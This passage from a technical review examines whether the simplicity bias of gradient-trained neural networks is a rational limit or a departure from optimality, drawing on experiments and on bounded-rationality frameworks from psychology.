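The studies disagree partly because they used very different amounts of data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested some of the amounts in between. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. From these estimates they could work out the accuracy that guessing weights at random would almost certainly produce, without waiting for a guess to succeed. The table gives their basic network's test accuracy at sorting handwritten digits into ten classes.

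| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient training, all images per step | Gradient training, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient training, measured in percentage points, fell by more than half between 30 and 600 images in all six combinations of dataset and architecture. Most of the drop came before 300 images. From 300 to 600, the advantage with small batches grew slightly in three of the six combinations.

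The trend also depends on whether the advantage of gradient training is measured as a difference or a ratio. On this dataset, the difference shrinks with more images while the ratio grows. In the table, with 30 images, random weights make 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient training, and with 600 they make 2.2 times as many.

Still, the trend in percentage points would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD with 16 images and Mingard's team found none with 10,000. Pakman and colleagues also cite Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who used larger datasets and found that typical well-fitting weights often did as well as carefully tuned SGD. The disagreement about width remains, because wider networks did better in Pakman's experiments even with random weights. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the particular networks and datasets.

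Peleg and Hein also trained their narrowest network on 400 images, and it fitted them all and did well on new ones. Good weights for this network therefore existed, but SGD had not found them with only a few training images. Wider networks trained on the same few images did better on new ones. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the narrow network's shortfall is mainly estimation error, and the size of this error depends on which of the many perfect fits the training method returns.

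### Learning the activation function

If the activation function, the fixed function inside each unit, sets much of the bias, a different one might suit some tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function's shape from data, representing it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. In each round, an inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation held fixed, and an outer loop then moved the points to lower the loss on held-out data. The new weights prevented the activation from adapting to one particular network.

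On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activations were barely better than ReLU. The search ended at a smooth version of ReLU, much like the popular GeLU, when it started from ReLU, but it found wave-shaped functions that did equally well when it started from a flat line.

Next, they kept the same images and network but had the network output the class number as a quantity, with squared error as the loss, instead of choosing among ten classes. Accuracy fell, learned activations now gave clear improvements, and the networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. One likely reason is that numbering the classes forces the output to change sharply. If an image changes gradually from a 1 into a 9, the output has to jump from 1 to 9, because the values between stand for other digits.

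The images were the same in both tasks, so the difference came from the target and the loss, which the experiment doesn't separate. The loss can matter by itself, as it does in Puli's shortcut task, where cross-entropy favors large margins.

Tables of data, such as customer records, gave a similar result. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, which split the data with yes-or-no questions. Learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and simple functions did best on some of them.

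*Neural Redshift* has a cleaner example of a mismatch. The label depended on the remainder when the sum of several whole numbers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations learned every version once the researchers scaled up the inputs to their units by the right amount.

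These gains show that the usual preference for simple functions is an assumption that suits some data better than others. Changing the activation also changes the model class, though, so a better ReLU network may not have existed.

### Why two layers learn strong patterns first

The update rule and the architecture can also combine to produce a bias that neither produces alone. The simplest case is a linear network with two layers of weights, which computes $W_2W_1x$. If its hidden layer is wide enough, it can represent exactly the same functions as a single weight matrix.

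Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The singular value decomposition, which Yunis applied to trained weights, splits the correct linear map into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$, its singular value. If the starting weights are small and line up with these patterns, each pattern develops independently. Let $a$ be its strength in the first layer and $b$ its strength in the second. The network's overall response to the pattern is $u=ab$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

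$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting response. Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which is still tiny. The response then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The waiting time is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so strong patterns come first.

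With a single layer, the equation is $du/dt=s-u$, so every pattern completes the same fraction of its growth in the same time, whatever its strength. Both cases have the same loss, data, update rule and set of available functions, and differ only in how the weights combine.

### Equalising the rates with Muon

Muon, the optimiser that failed to make Yunis's networks use the vehicles in MNIST-CIFAR, changes this order. It decomposes each layer's update in the same way, as $G=USV^{\top}$, then sets all the strengths in $S$ to 1, which leaves $UV^{\top}$. In practice it uses a fast approximation and adds momentum. In the two-layer linear network, $a$ and $b$ then grow at a constant rate until the pattern fits, so $u=(\sqrt{u_0}+t)^2$. All the patterns grow together, and a pattern of strength $s$ is complete after a time of about $\sqrt s$, so the weakest is complete first.

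The table shows the time each pattern takes to reach half its final strength, with $u_0=0.001$. The last column uses a different unit of time, so only the order within each column matters.

| Strength of the pattern | One layer, gradient descent | Two layers, gradient descent | Two layers, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |

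All three methods eventually learn every pattern here, so they end at the same function. The order in which they learn the patterns affects the result when training stops early or when several functions fit the data.

Dragutinović and colleagues built a task where several functions fit the training data. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in a different way, and the network had to produce the right output through any of seven output channels. It trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. All its layers were linear, and every pairing shared a middle layer large enough to memorise the trained pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network was also right on the other 35 pairings, while the Muon network was right only on the 14 trained pairings.

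The two networks had the same architecture, data and loss, so comparing them gives unusually clear evidence that the update rule has an effect. With SGD, the shared layer ended with only about four strong directions, which is all the task needs. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that if an algorithm only ever converges on part of the model class, its effective capacity can be smaller than that of the whole class.

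Learning features one at a time does not always help. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate clusters of points. SGD found an almost straight boundary, while Adam found a curved one that was closer to the Bayes-optimal boundary and more accurate on new points from the same distribution.

Dragutinović and colleagues created a shortcut by adding one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did. If the pixel and the shape then indicated different labels, the SGD network mostly followed the shape, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The advantage reversed as the pixel became brighter, because the pixel was now the stronger feature and SGD learned it first, while Muon still learned both together. SGD's bias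 therefore helps when the strongest feature is also the one that will remain reliable.

### How long the starting weights matter

The large starting weights that distorted the comparison between SGD and guessing can keep affecting a network throughout training, depending on the optimizer. When Das and colleagues trained image classifiers with SGD, test accuracy varied by 26.5 points between different scales of starting weights. With the same data, step size and number of passes, the spread was only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. Training with SGD for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely reduced its spread.

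These networks rescale their internal values after most layers, so larger starting weights hardly change the function a network starts with. They mainly make each update smaller relative to the weights. The spread is therefore better evidence about training than about the functions that random networks compute.

To explain why extra passes did not help, Das and colleagues propose that SGD forgets its starting scale on a clock given by

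$$T=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the size of step $k$. A tenfold larger step size speeds up this clock a hundredfold. Smaller batches speed it up twice over, because they appear in the formula and also mean more steps per pass. The table compares their measured spreads with the clock, assuming that the runs otherwise followed the same schedule.

| Batch size | Initial step size | Passes | Clock, relative to first row | Spread in test accuracy |
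|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 1 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 17 | almost unchanged |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 64 | 22.8 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 100 | 23.8 points |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 6,400 | 9.7 points |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 | 8.1 points |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 640,000 | 4.5 points |

Apart from a one-point reversal, the spread falls steadily as training time increases. Weight decay reduces it faster. With a step size of 0.01 and a strong penalty, the spread was 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

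SGD can therefore have quite different biases, depending on the step size, batch size and penalty. The study measured only how the overall scale of the starting weights affected the result. A network could become independent of this scale and still depend on the direction in which its weights started, as the two-weight model did.

### Common words before longer patterns

Language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that very early in training, a model's predictions match how common each word is, regardless of the words before it. The predictions then come to match the frequencies of word pairs, then triples, and so on. This order holds across model sizes and architectures. Image classifiers trained with SGD similarly learn the average of each class first, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later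 more complex statistics.

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. Patterns with simple descriptions may be more common in the data, either because they are more common in nature or because of how people collect data. In that case, the apparent bias towards simplicity would come from the data.

This objection applies especially to language, because a short context always occurs at least as often as a longer one that contains it. Suppose "of" makes up 3% of a text and "because of" makes up 0.01%. After 10,000 words, a learner has about 300 examples of what follows "of" but only one of what follows "because of". Even a program that just counts words would learn to predict from single words before pairs. The order of learning in language models is therefore weak evidence for a bias in networks or in SGD.

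How often a feature appears in the data can't explain everything, though. In the sine-wave experiments, every wave was present across the whole range of inputs, and training fitted the low-frequency waves first even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. In Shah's datasets, every example had both a linear feature and slabs, so neither was more common. And random networks compute simple functions before they have received any data.

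The update rule also affects how strongly a pattern's frequency determines when it is learned. In a two-layer linear network, a more frequent pattern generally has a larger singular value, so gradient descent learns it sooner. Equalised updates remove much of this advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with such updates learned common and rare kinds of data at more even rates. Researchers could separate the effects of frequency and simplicity in language by training models on artificial text in which a long pattern occurs more often than a short, unrelated one.

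### The same picture drawn by two networks

Different training methods can also produce networks with the same outputs but different internal structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for each position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites among random variations. The researchers trained the other with SGD to reproduce the finished picture.

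The networks produced nearly identical pictures but differed internally. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes to the SGD network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the skull's parts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such disorder could make networks worse at generalising and at learning new things.

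The SGD network reproduces the picture almost as well as the best network the architecture allows. It falls short only if the measure includes something else, such as how easily someone can modify the picture. The comparison also covers few pictures and does not isolate the update rule. The evolved networks started small and grew over many generations, as visitors chose pictures they found interesting, usually without aiming for a skull. Visitors may also have favoured networks whose variations kept the parts of a picture intact. SGD had one fixed target from the start. Training a network with SGD on the same series of intermediate pictures would show how much of the difference comes from SGD and how much from the sequence of targets.

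## Part of the bound or a departure from optimality

On the noisy slab data, networks scored about 95%, although the same architectures could score about 100%. The networks fell about 5 points short of their best if the architecture is the only limit, but 95% may have been the best they could do if the limits also include SGD and having only 40,000 examples. These two descriptions differ only in which causes of the bias are treated as fixed, so knowing the causes doesn't settle which description to use.

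Researchers have defended or implied four ways to distinguish part of the bound from a departure from optimality. The first counts only the architecture as part of the bound. The second adds constraints specified in advance, and the third adds the whole training process. The fourth evaluates the training rule instead of the trained network.

### Counting only the architecture

Russell and Subramanian define the optimal program as the one that scores highest among all the programs a machine can run. If we apply their definition to networks, the bias of gradient training is a departure from optimality whenever another setting of the weights would score higher than the one training finds.

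Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, brought the definition into psychology and drew a distinction that supports this strict reading. The agent uses its own time and memory to run a program, but the theorist does the computation needed to find the best one. Lewis and colleagues were writing about people. If their distinction also applies to networks, the difficulty of finding good weights by gradient descent is no reason to lower the standard.

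A standard that ignores how training works can also help explain training. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) recommends comparing a model with the ideal solution even when the model only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show what still needs explaining. For example, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A perfect counter would do equally well on both. GPT-4 probably did better on 30 because it learned by predicting text, where 30 is more common than 29. If the standard had been the best counting that text prediction produces, there would have been no deviation to explain.

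But the strict standard can require knowledge that the data don't contain. In the two-weight example, the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit the only training example perfectly. A learner that returns the wrong pair falls short of the best in class, but any learner would need luck or prior knowledge to return the right one.

### Adding costs stated in advance

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, allow for more limits. They study heuristics, the quick mental strategies people use for judgements and decisions, and define the best heuristic for a given brain as

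$$h^\star=\arg\max_{h}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of time and effort}]\Big)$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points and each second of thought takes away 1 point. A careful method that takes 10 seconds and is right 95% of the time averages 85 points. A quick method that takes 2 seconds and is right 90% of the time averages 88, so it is better despite its extra mistakes. If each second takes away only half a point, the careful method is better, averaging 90 points to the quick method's 89.

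Lieder and Griffiths then relax the definition further to account for people's limited experience of the world. Under their definition, the best heuristic is the one that does best on average across all the environments consistent with what people have learned. This removes the objection about the two-weight example, because a network trained on one example can be optimal for the information in that example even if it turns out to be wrong.

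Two of the case studies use this approach. Marty and colleagues penalise a model for each bit needed to describe it, and call memorisation rational when data are scarce. Wurgaft and colleagues give complex predictors a low prior probability and conclude that a network can be close to Bayes-optimal even when its training loss is higher than it needs to be.

However, description length is an odd measure of the resources a network uses. A trained network stores the same number of weights and does the same arithmetic whether it computes a simple function or a complicated one, so a longer description doesn't make it larger or slower. Description length could still matter if complicated functions are harder to find, but it would then measure the difficulty of training, which Lewis and colleagues' distinction leaves out. It could also matter if complicated functions are more likely to fail on new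 data, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Adding the whole training process

One could also count the starting weights, the loss, the update rule and the number of steps as limits. None of the work discussed here defends this position outright, but some of it suggests it. Lieder and Griffiths write that the processes that adapt people to their environment are limited, so we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss effective capacity, the range of functions that a learning procedure can reach in practice.

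The argument for this position is practical. If no feasible training run can find a setting of the weights, an engineer can no more use that setting than run a program too large for the computer's memory. It therefore seems fair to leave that setting out of the comparison.

But "what training can reach" has two meanings. It can mean every function that the training method would return for some set of training data. A network can fail to meet this standard. SGD learned the slabs when the linear feature was absent, so it can reach a slab rule, but the networks trained on the noisy data still fell short of that rule. The reachable set is also very large. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave images random labels and found that standard networks fitted them almost perfectly. Training can therefore reach functions that match almost any labelling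 of those images, including useless ones.

The phrase can also mean the function that training returns from a particular dataset, set of starting weights and order of examples. Fixing all three usually leaves only one possible function, so that function is trivially the best.

### Judging the training rule

Instead of asking whether one trained network is optimal, one can ask whether the rule that produced it is a good rule. The training rule then plays the part of the program, and a range of tasks plays the part of the environment. Russell and Subramanian don't take this step, but their definition is easy to adapt:

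$$A^\star=\arg\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim T}\big[R_T(A(S))\big]$$

Here $p(T)$ is the probability of task $T$, $S$ is a training set from that task, $A(S)$ is the network that rule $A$ returns, and $R_T$ is the network's expected loss on new examples. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains all rules that stay within given limits on data and computing time.

Russell and Subramanian's argument for judging programs instead of single decisions also applies to training methods. I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should choose the best amount and kind of deliberation for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that working out the best deliberation can be harder than the decision itself, so they instead judge a program over all the situations it will meet. Similarly, choosing the ideal training method for each dataset would often require already knowing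 the answer. A good training rule has to do well without that knowledge, so it will do badly on some datasets. Lieder and Griffiths make a related point about people, writing that a complete theory needs a bounded-optimal mechanism for learning to become resource-rational.

On this view, whether simplicity bias helps or hurts depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a rule that favours simple functions scores 90% on tasks with simple answers and 60% on tasks with complicated ones, while a more flexible rule scores 80% on both. The biased rule is better on average if more than two thirds of tasks have simple answers. The learned activation functions fit this pattern, since they barely improved on ReLU for image classification but did better on many tabular datasets.

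Lewis and colleagues give a human example of how much the environment matters. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 7 and 2. People choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right choice is A and 2, because only an A without a 7 breaks the rule. In one study, 4% of people chose those cards, while 46% chose A and 7.

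Lewis and colleagues followed an analysis by Oaksford and Chater to calculate how much information each choice would yield on average if people were testing such rules in everyday life.

| How common each of the two properties is | A and 7 | A and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of objects | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| 60% of objects | 46.3 | 86.3 |

The popular answer to the puzzle is wrong, but answering that way works better overall in a world where the properties are rare. Relying on a simple feature could likewise hurt a network on one dataset but help it on average across many. Showing this would require knowing how common each kind of task is, and nobody has measured this distribution, $p(T)$, for the tasks people give to networks.

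### When every network is optimal

If the bound includes everything that determined the result, every trained network is optimal by definition, so calling a network optimal gives no information about it. Even a network trained for a single step would be optimal, as would one whose training code has a bug that makes each update raise the loss.

The same problem can arise more gradually, when a researcher claims that some behaviour is optimal under a certain limit, finds that it isn't, and keeps adding limits until it is. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) describe something close to this as normal practice. When a prediction fails, they revise the theory of the limits and test again, so the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that careless assumptions about mental limits can lead a model to overfit behaviour that is accidental or truly irrational.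 They also report that some psychologists see many heuristics as kluges, makeshift solutions left over from evolution that no optimality principle would explain.

Lewis and colleagues, who support the approach, point out that the behaviour under study plays no part in deriving the best program. The machine, the environment and the measure of success determine that program, and its behaviour may or may not match what people do. This answers the charge of circularity as long as the limits stay fixed. The reply is weaker when the researcher also estimates the limits from the same behaviour, which Lewis and colleagues allow.

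They also compare rival sets of limits. In a model of eye movements during a reading task, they removed some of the visual system's delays and recomputed the best strategy each time. The version with all the delays matched people's eye movements most closely, even when the noise level was fitted separately for each version, which suggests that the delays helped to explain the behaviour.

In another study, people had to respond to a tone and a picture in quick succession. The best strategy produced a certain pattern of response times whether or not a machine was limited to selecting one response at a time. Many psychologists had taken that pattern as evidence that the mind has this limit. Someone could make a similar mistake about the networks in Shah's experiments. Their behaviour alone suggested that they couldn't represent slabs, but the same architectures learned slabs easily when the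 linear feature was missing.

The approach can also lead to the conclusion that behaviour is suboptimal. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people gather more information before simple perceptual decisions than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. They allow an analysis to end with such a mismatch if the researchers have made a reasonable effort to model the limits from the available evidence.

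Finally, resource-rational analysis may not need to prove that anyone is rational. In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, their reply to commentaries on the article, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call it a methodological advance. It can help generate hypotheses about how the mind works even if people often fall short of rationality. But if optimality is only a working assumption, a successful model is not enough to show that the behaviour is optimal. The same applies to networks whose behaviour fits a rational model.

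Researchers who study networks have less excuse than psychologists for relying on adjustable limits. As Ku and colleagues point out, they know exactly what the network was trained to minimise. They can also change the amount of data, the number of training steps or the width of a layer and train again. Psychologists can seldom make comparable changes to a person's working memory.

### Why simplicity needs its own defence

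Even with a clearly stated cost, a preference for simple functions is rational only if there is a good reason for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the usual justification, Occam's razor, is missing a step.

Classical learning theory justifies one kind of simplicity, the finite capacity of a model class. Capacity measures how flexibly the members of the class can fit any possible sample. If it is finite and there are enough examples, then with high probability every member's training error is close to its true error, whatever the source of the data. For 1,000 functions fixed in advance and 10,000 examples, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the two errors are within about 2.3 percentage points of each other for every function.

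This guarantee depends on the size of the class, not on how simple each function is, so it would be the same for 1,000 straight lines or 1,000 very intricate curves. A class defined by a short formula can also have high capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have only one adjustable number but form a class of infinite capacity.

This theory generally gives no useful guarantee for large networks, because their function classes are flexible enough to fit random labels. According to newer explanations, training produces a simple function out of the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that proponents of these explanations identify a bias in training, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that such a preference is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this last step for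 individual functions. Existing bounds based on the size of the weights apply to classes of functions, and they are usually too loose to be useful when the network fits the training data perfectly. Bounds based on how far a single network can be compressed are tighter, but only when the problem suits the compression method.

Suppose two rules fit all the data, one with a 10-bit description and the other with a 20-bit description. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the shorter rule by 1,024 to 1. If the two kinds of rule are equally common among such problems, a learner with this prior is 99.9% confident in the shorter rule but right only half the time. The learner reasons correctly from its prior, so the error comes from the prior.

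The claims that networks choose rationally therefore depend on the prior that Wurgaft and colleagues assume, or on the coding costs that Marty and colleagues measure. Neither study shows that the prior or the costs suit the problems networks have to solve.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to supply the missing reason, without endorsing any. One is to assume that the world is simple, but they find this too strong an assumption to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. A more modest option is to defend the preference separately for each field of application. All of these are claims about which tasks networks are used for, so they would help to fill in the unknown $p(T)$ when judging a training rule. The lack of a theorem doesn't show that the preference is bad, because a training method's long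 record of success on photographs is good evidence for using it on photographs.

### Three tests for a claimed limit

The replies to the triviality objection suggest three tests for any claim that a network did the best it could under some limit:

1. Did the researchers state the cost before fitting it to the network's behaviour?
2. Did they measure the cost separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain?
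3. Does the gap to best in class change as predicted when the resource changes and everything else stays the same?

The first two follow from Lieder and Griffiths' advice to base limits on independent measurements. When researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths advise judging the model by how well it predicts other behaviour. The third adapts Lewis and colleagues' method of removing a limit and working out the consequences.

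If a claim passes all three, the resource it identifies does limit the network, but training may still not make the best use of that resource. A training rule falls short if another rule gets a better result from the same data and computing time.

The table gives the test results for the seven groups of experiments. Multiplication and modular addition have separate rows because their results differ. Every row is a departure from optimality if only the architecture counts as a limit, and none is if the whole training run counts. The verdicts therefore depend on whether anyone has identified a specific limit that explains the gap.

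| Case | Measure missed | Size of the gap | What closes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | Training loss after limited training | 97% of the frequency-10 wave left after 300 steps, in the worked example | More steps, Fourier features or preconditioned updates | Limited by steps, but other update rules need fewer |
| Noisy simple feature | In-distribution accuracy | 5–6 points | Removing the simple feature | Departure, unless a data cost explains it |
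| Backgrounds and other shortcuts | In-distribution accuracy (linear task); worst-group accuracy (Waterbirds) | About 16 points; at least 17 points | A different loss | Departure |
| Coloured digits | In-distribution accuracy on small datasets | About 25 points while the network relies on colour | More examples | Limited by data, at a cost that depends on the learner |
| In-context learning | Training loss | Small, and smaller with more tasks | Longer training, at least with few tasks | Undecided, because part of the cost is fitted |
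| Parity | Training and in-distribution accuracy | Up to 50 points | More steps, or unevenly distributed bits | Limited by learning from averaged gradients |
| Multiplication | Training accuracy on whole products | About 99 points | Extra guidance on intermediate steps | Departure |
| Modular addition | Accuracy on new entries | Large before the jump, almost none after | More steps or more data | Limited by steps |

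Parity is the clearest case of a real limit. The statistical-query bound proves that learning parity takes a minimum number of steps, and training for more steps closed the gap. On small parities, ordinary networks came close to that minimum, so no method that learns from approximate averages could do much better. The limit applies only to such methods. Gaussian elimination learns parity quickly from few examples when the labels are correct, so neither data nor computing time was the obstacle.

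The sine waves pass the tests too. Basri and colleagues derived the relative training times from theory, and their measurements agreed well. But Gauss–Newton evens out those times, so gradient descent doesn't make the best use of a limited number of steps. Each Gauss–Newton step takes more computation, so either method could do better if the limit is on seconds instead of steps.

In modular addition, the formula from Truong and colleagues predicted the delay well in runs they had not used to set its constants. Lieder and Griffiths recommend this kind of check as a safeguard. The formula only partly meets the second test, however, because its constants came from training runs.

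For the coloured digits, Marty and colleagues fixed the cost in advance, and the gap shrank with more data, as predicted. The cost and the behaviour are not fully independent, because both came from the same kind of network. The result shows that a lack of data limited this learner, but it doesn't explain why the learner needs more data to learn shape than colour.

The evidence from in-context learning is mixed. The equation from Wurgaft and colleagues predicted held-out conditions, but they had fitted the strength of the preference for short programs to the networks' outputs. Wider networks memorised more, as expected if width were a limiting resource. However, the researchers had to refit the strength of the preference for each width, so the theory described this change but didn't predict its size. Program length also can't be the only factor, since Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold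 in a related task just by slowing one circuit's learning.

The shortcut results fail the tests because no one has identified a constraint that explains them. In the linear task and on Waterbirds, changing the loss improved results with the same examples and the same kind of model, so neither the data nor the architecture was the limit. Group DRO required group labels for the training images, but the equal-margin losses helped without them.

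Multiplication fails for a similar reason. Extra guidance closed the gap for the same small network, while more passes through the data and a deeper network did not help. A much longer run might still succeed, and a theory that predicted in advance how long that run must be would change this conclusion.

The noisy slab data offer the best chance of a decisive test. Ten million updates did not close the gap, so too few steps probably don't explain it, but too little data might. Researchers could measure how many bits it takes to learn the slabs alone, as Marty and colleagues did for the features of the digits. If it takes 10,000 bits more than learning the linear feature, networks trained on both should switch to the slabs at about 100,000 examples, because the slabs save about 0.1 bits per example. If the networks still relied on the linear feature at several times that number, the extra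 data needed to learn the slabs could not explain the missing 5 points.
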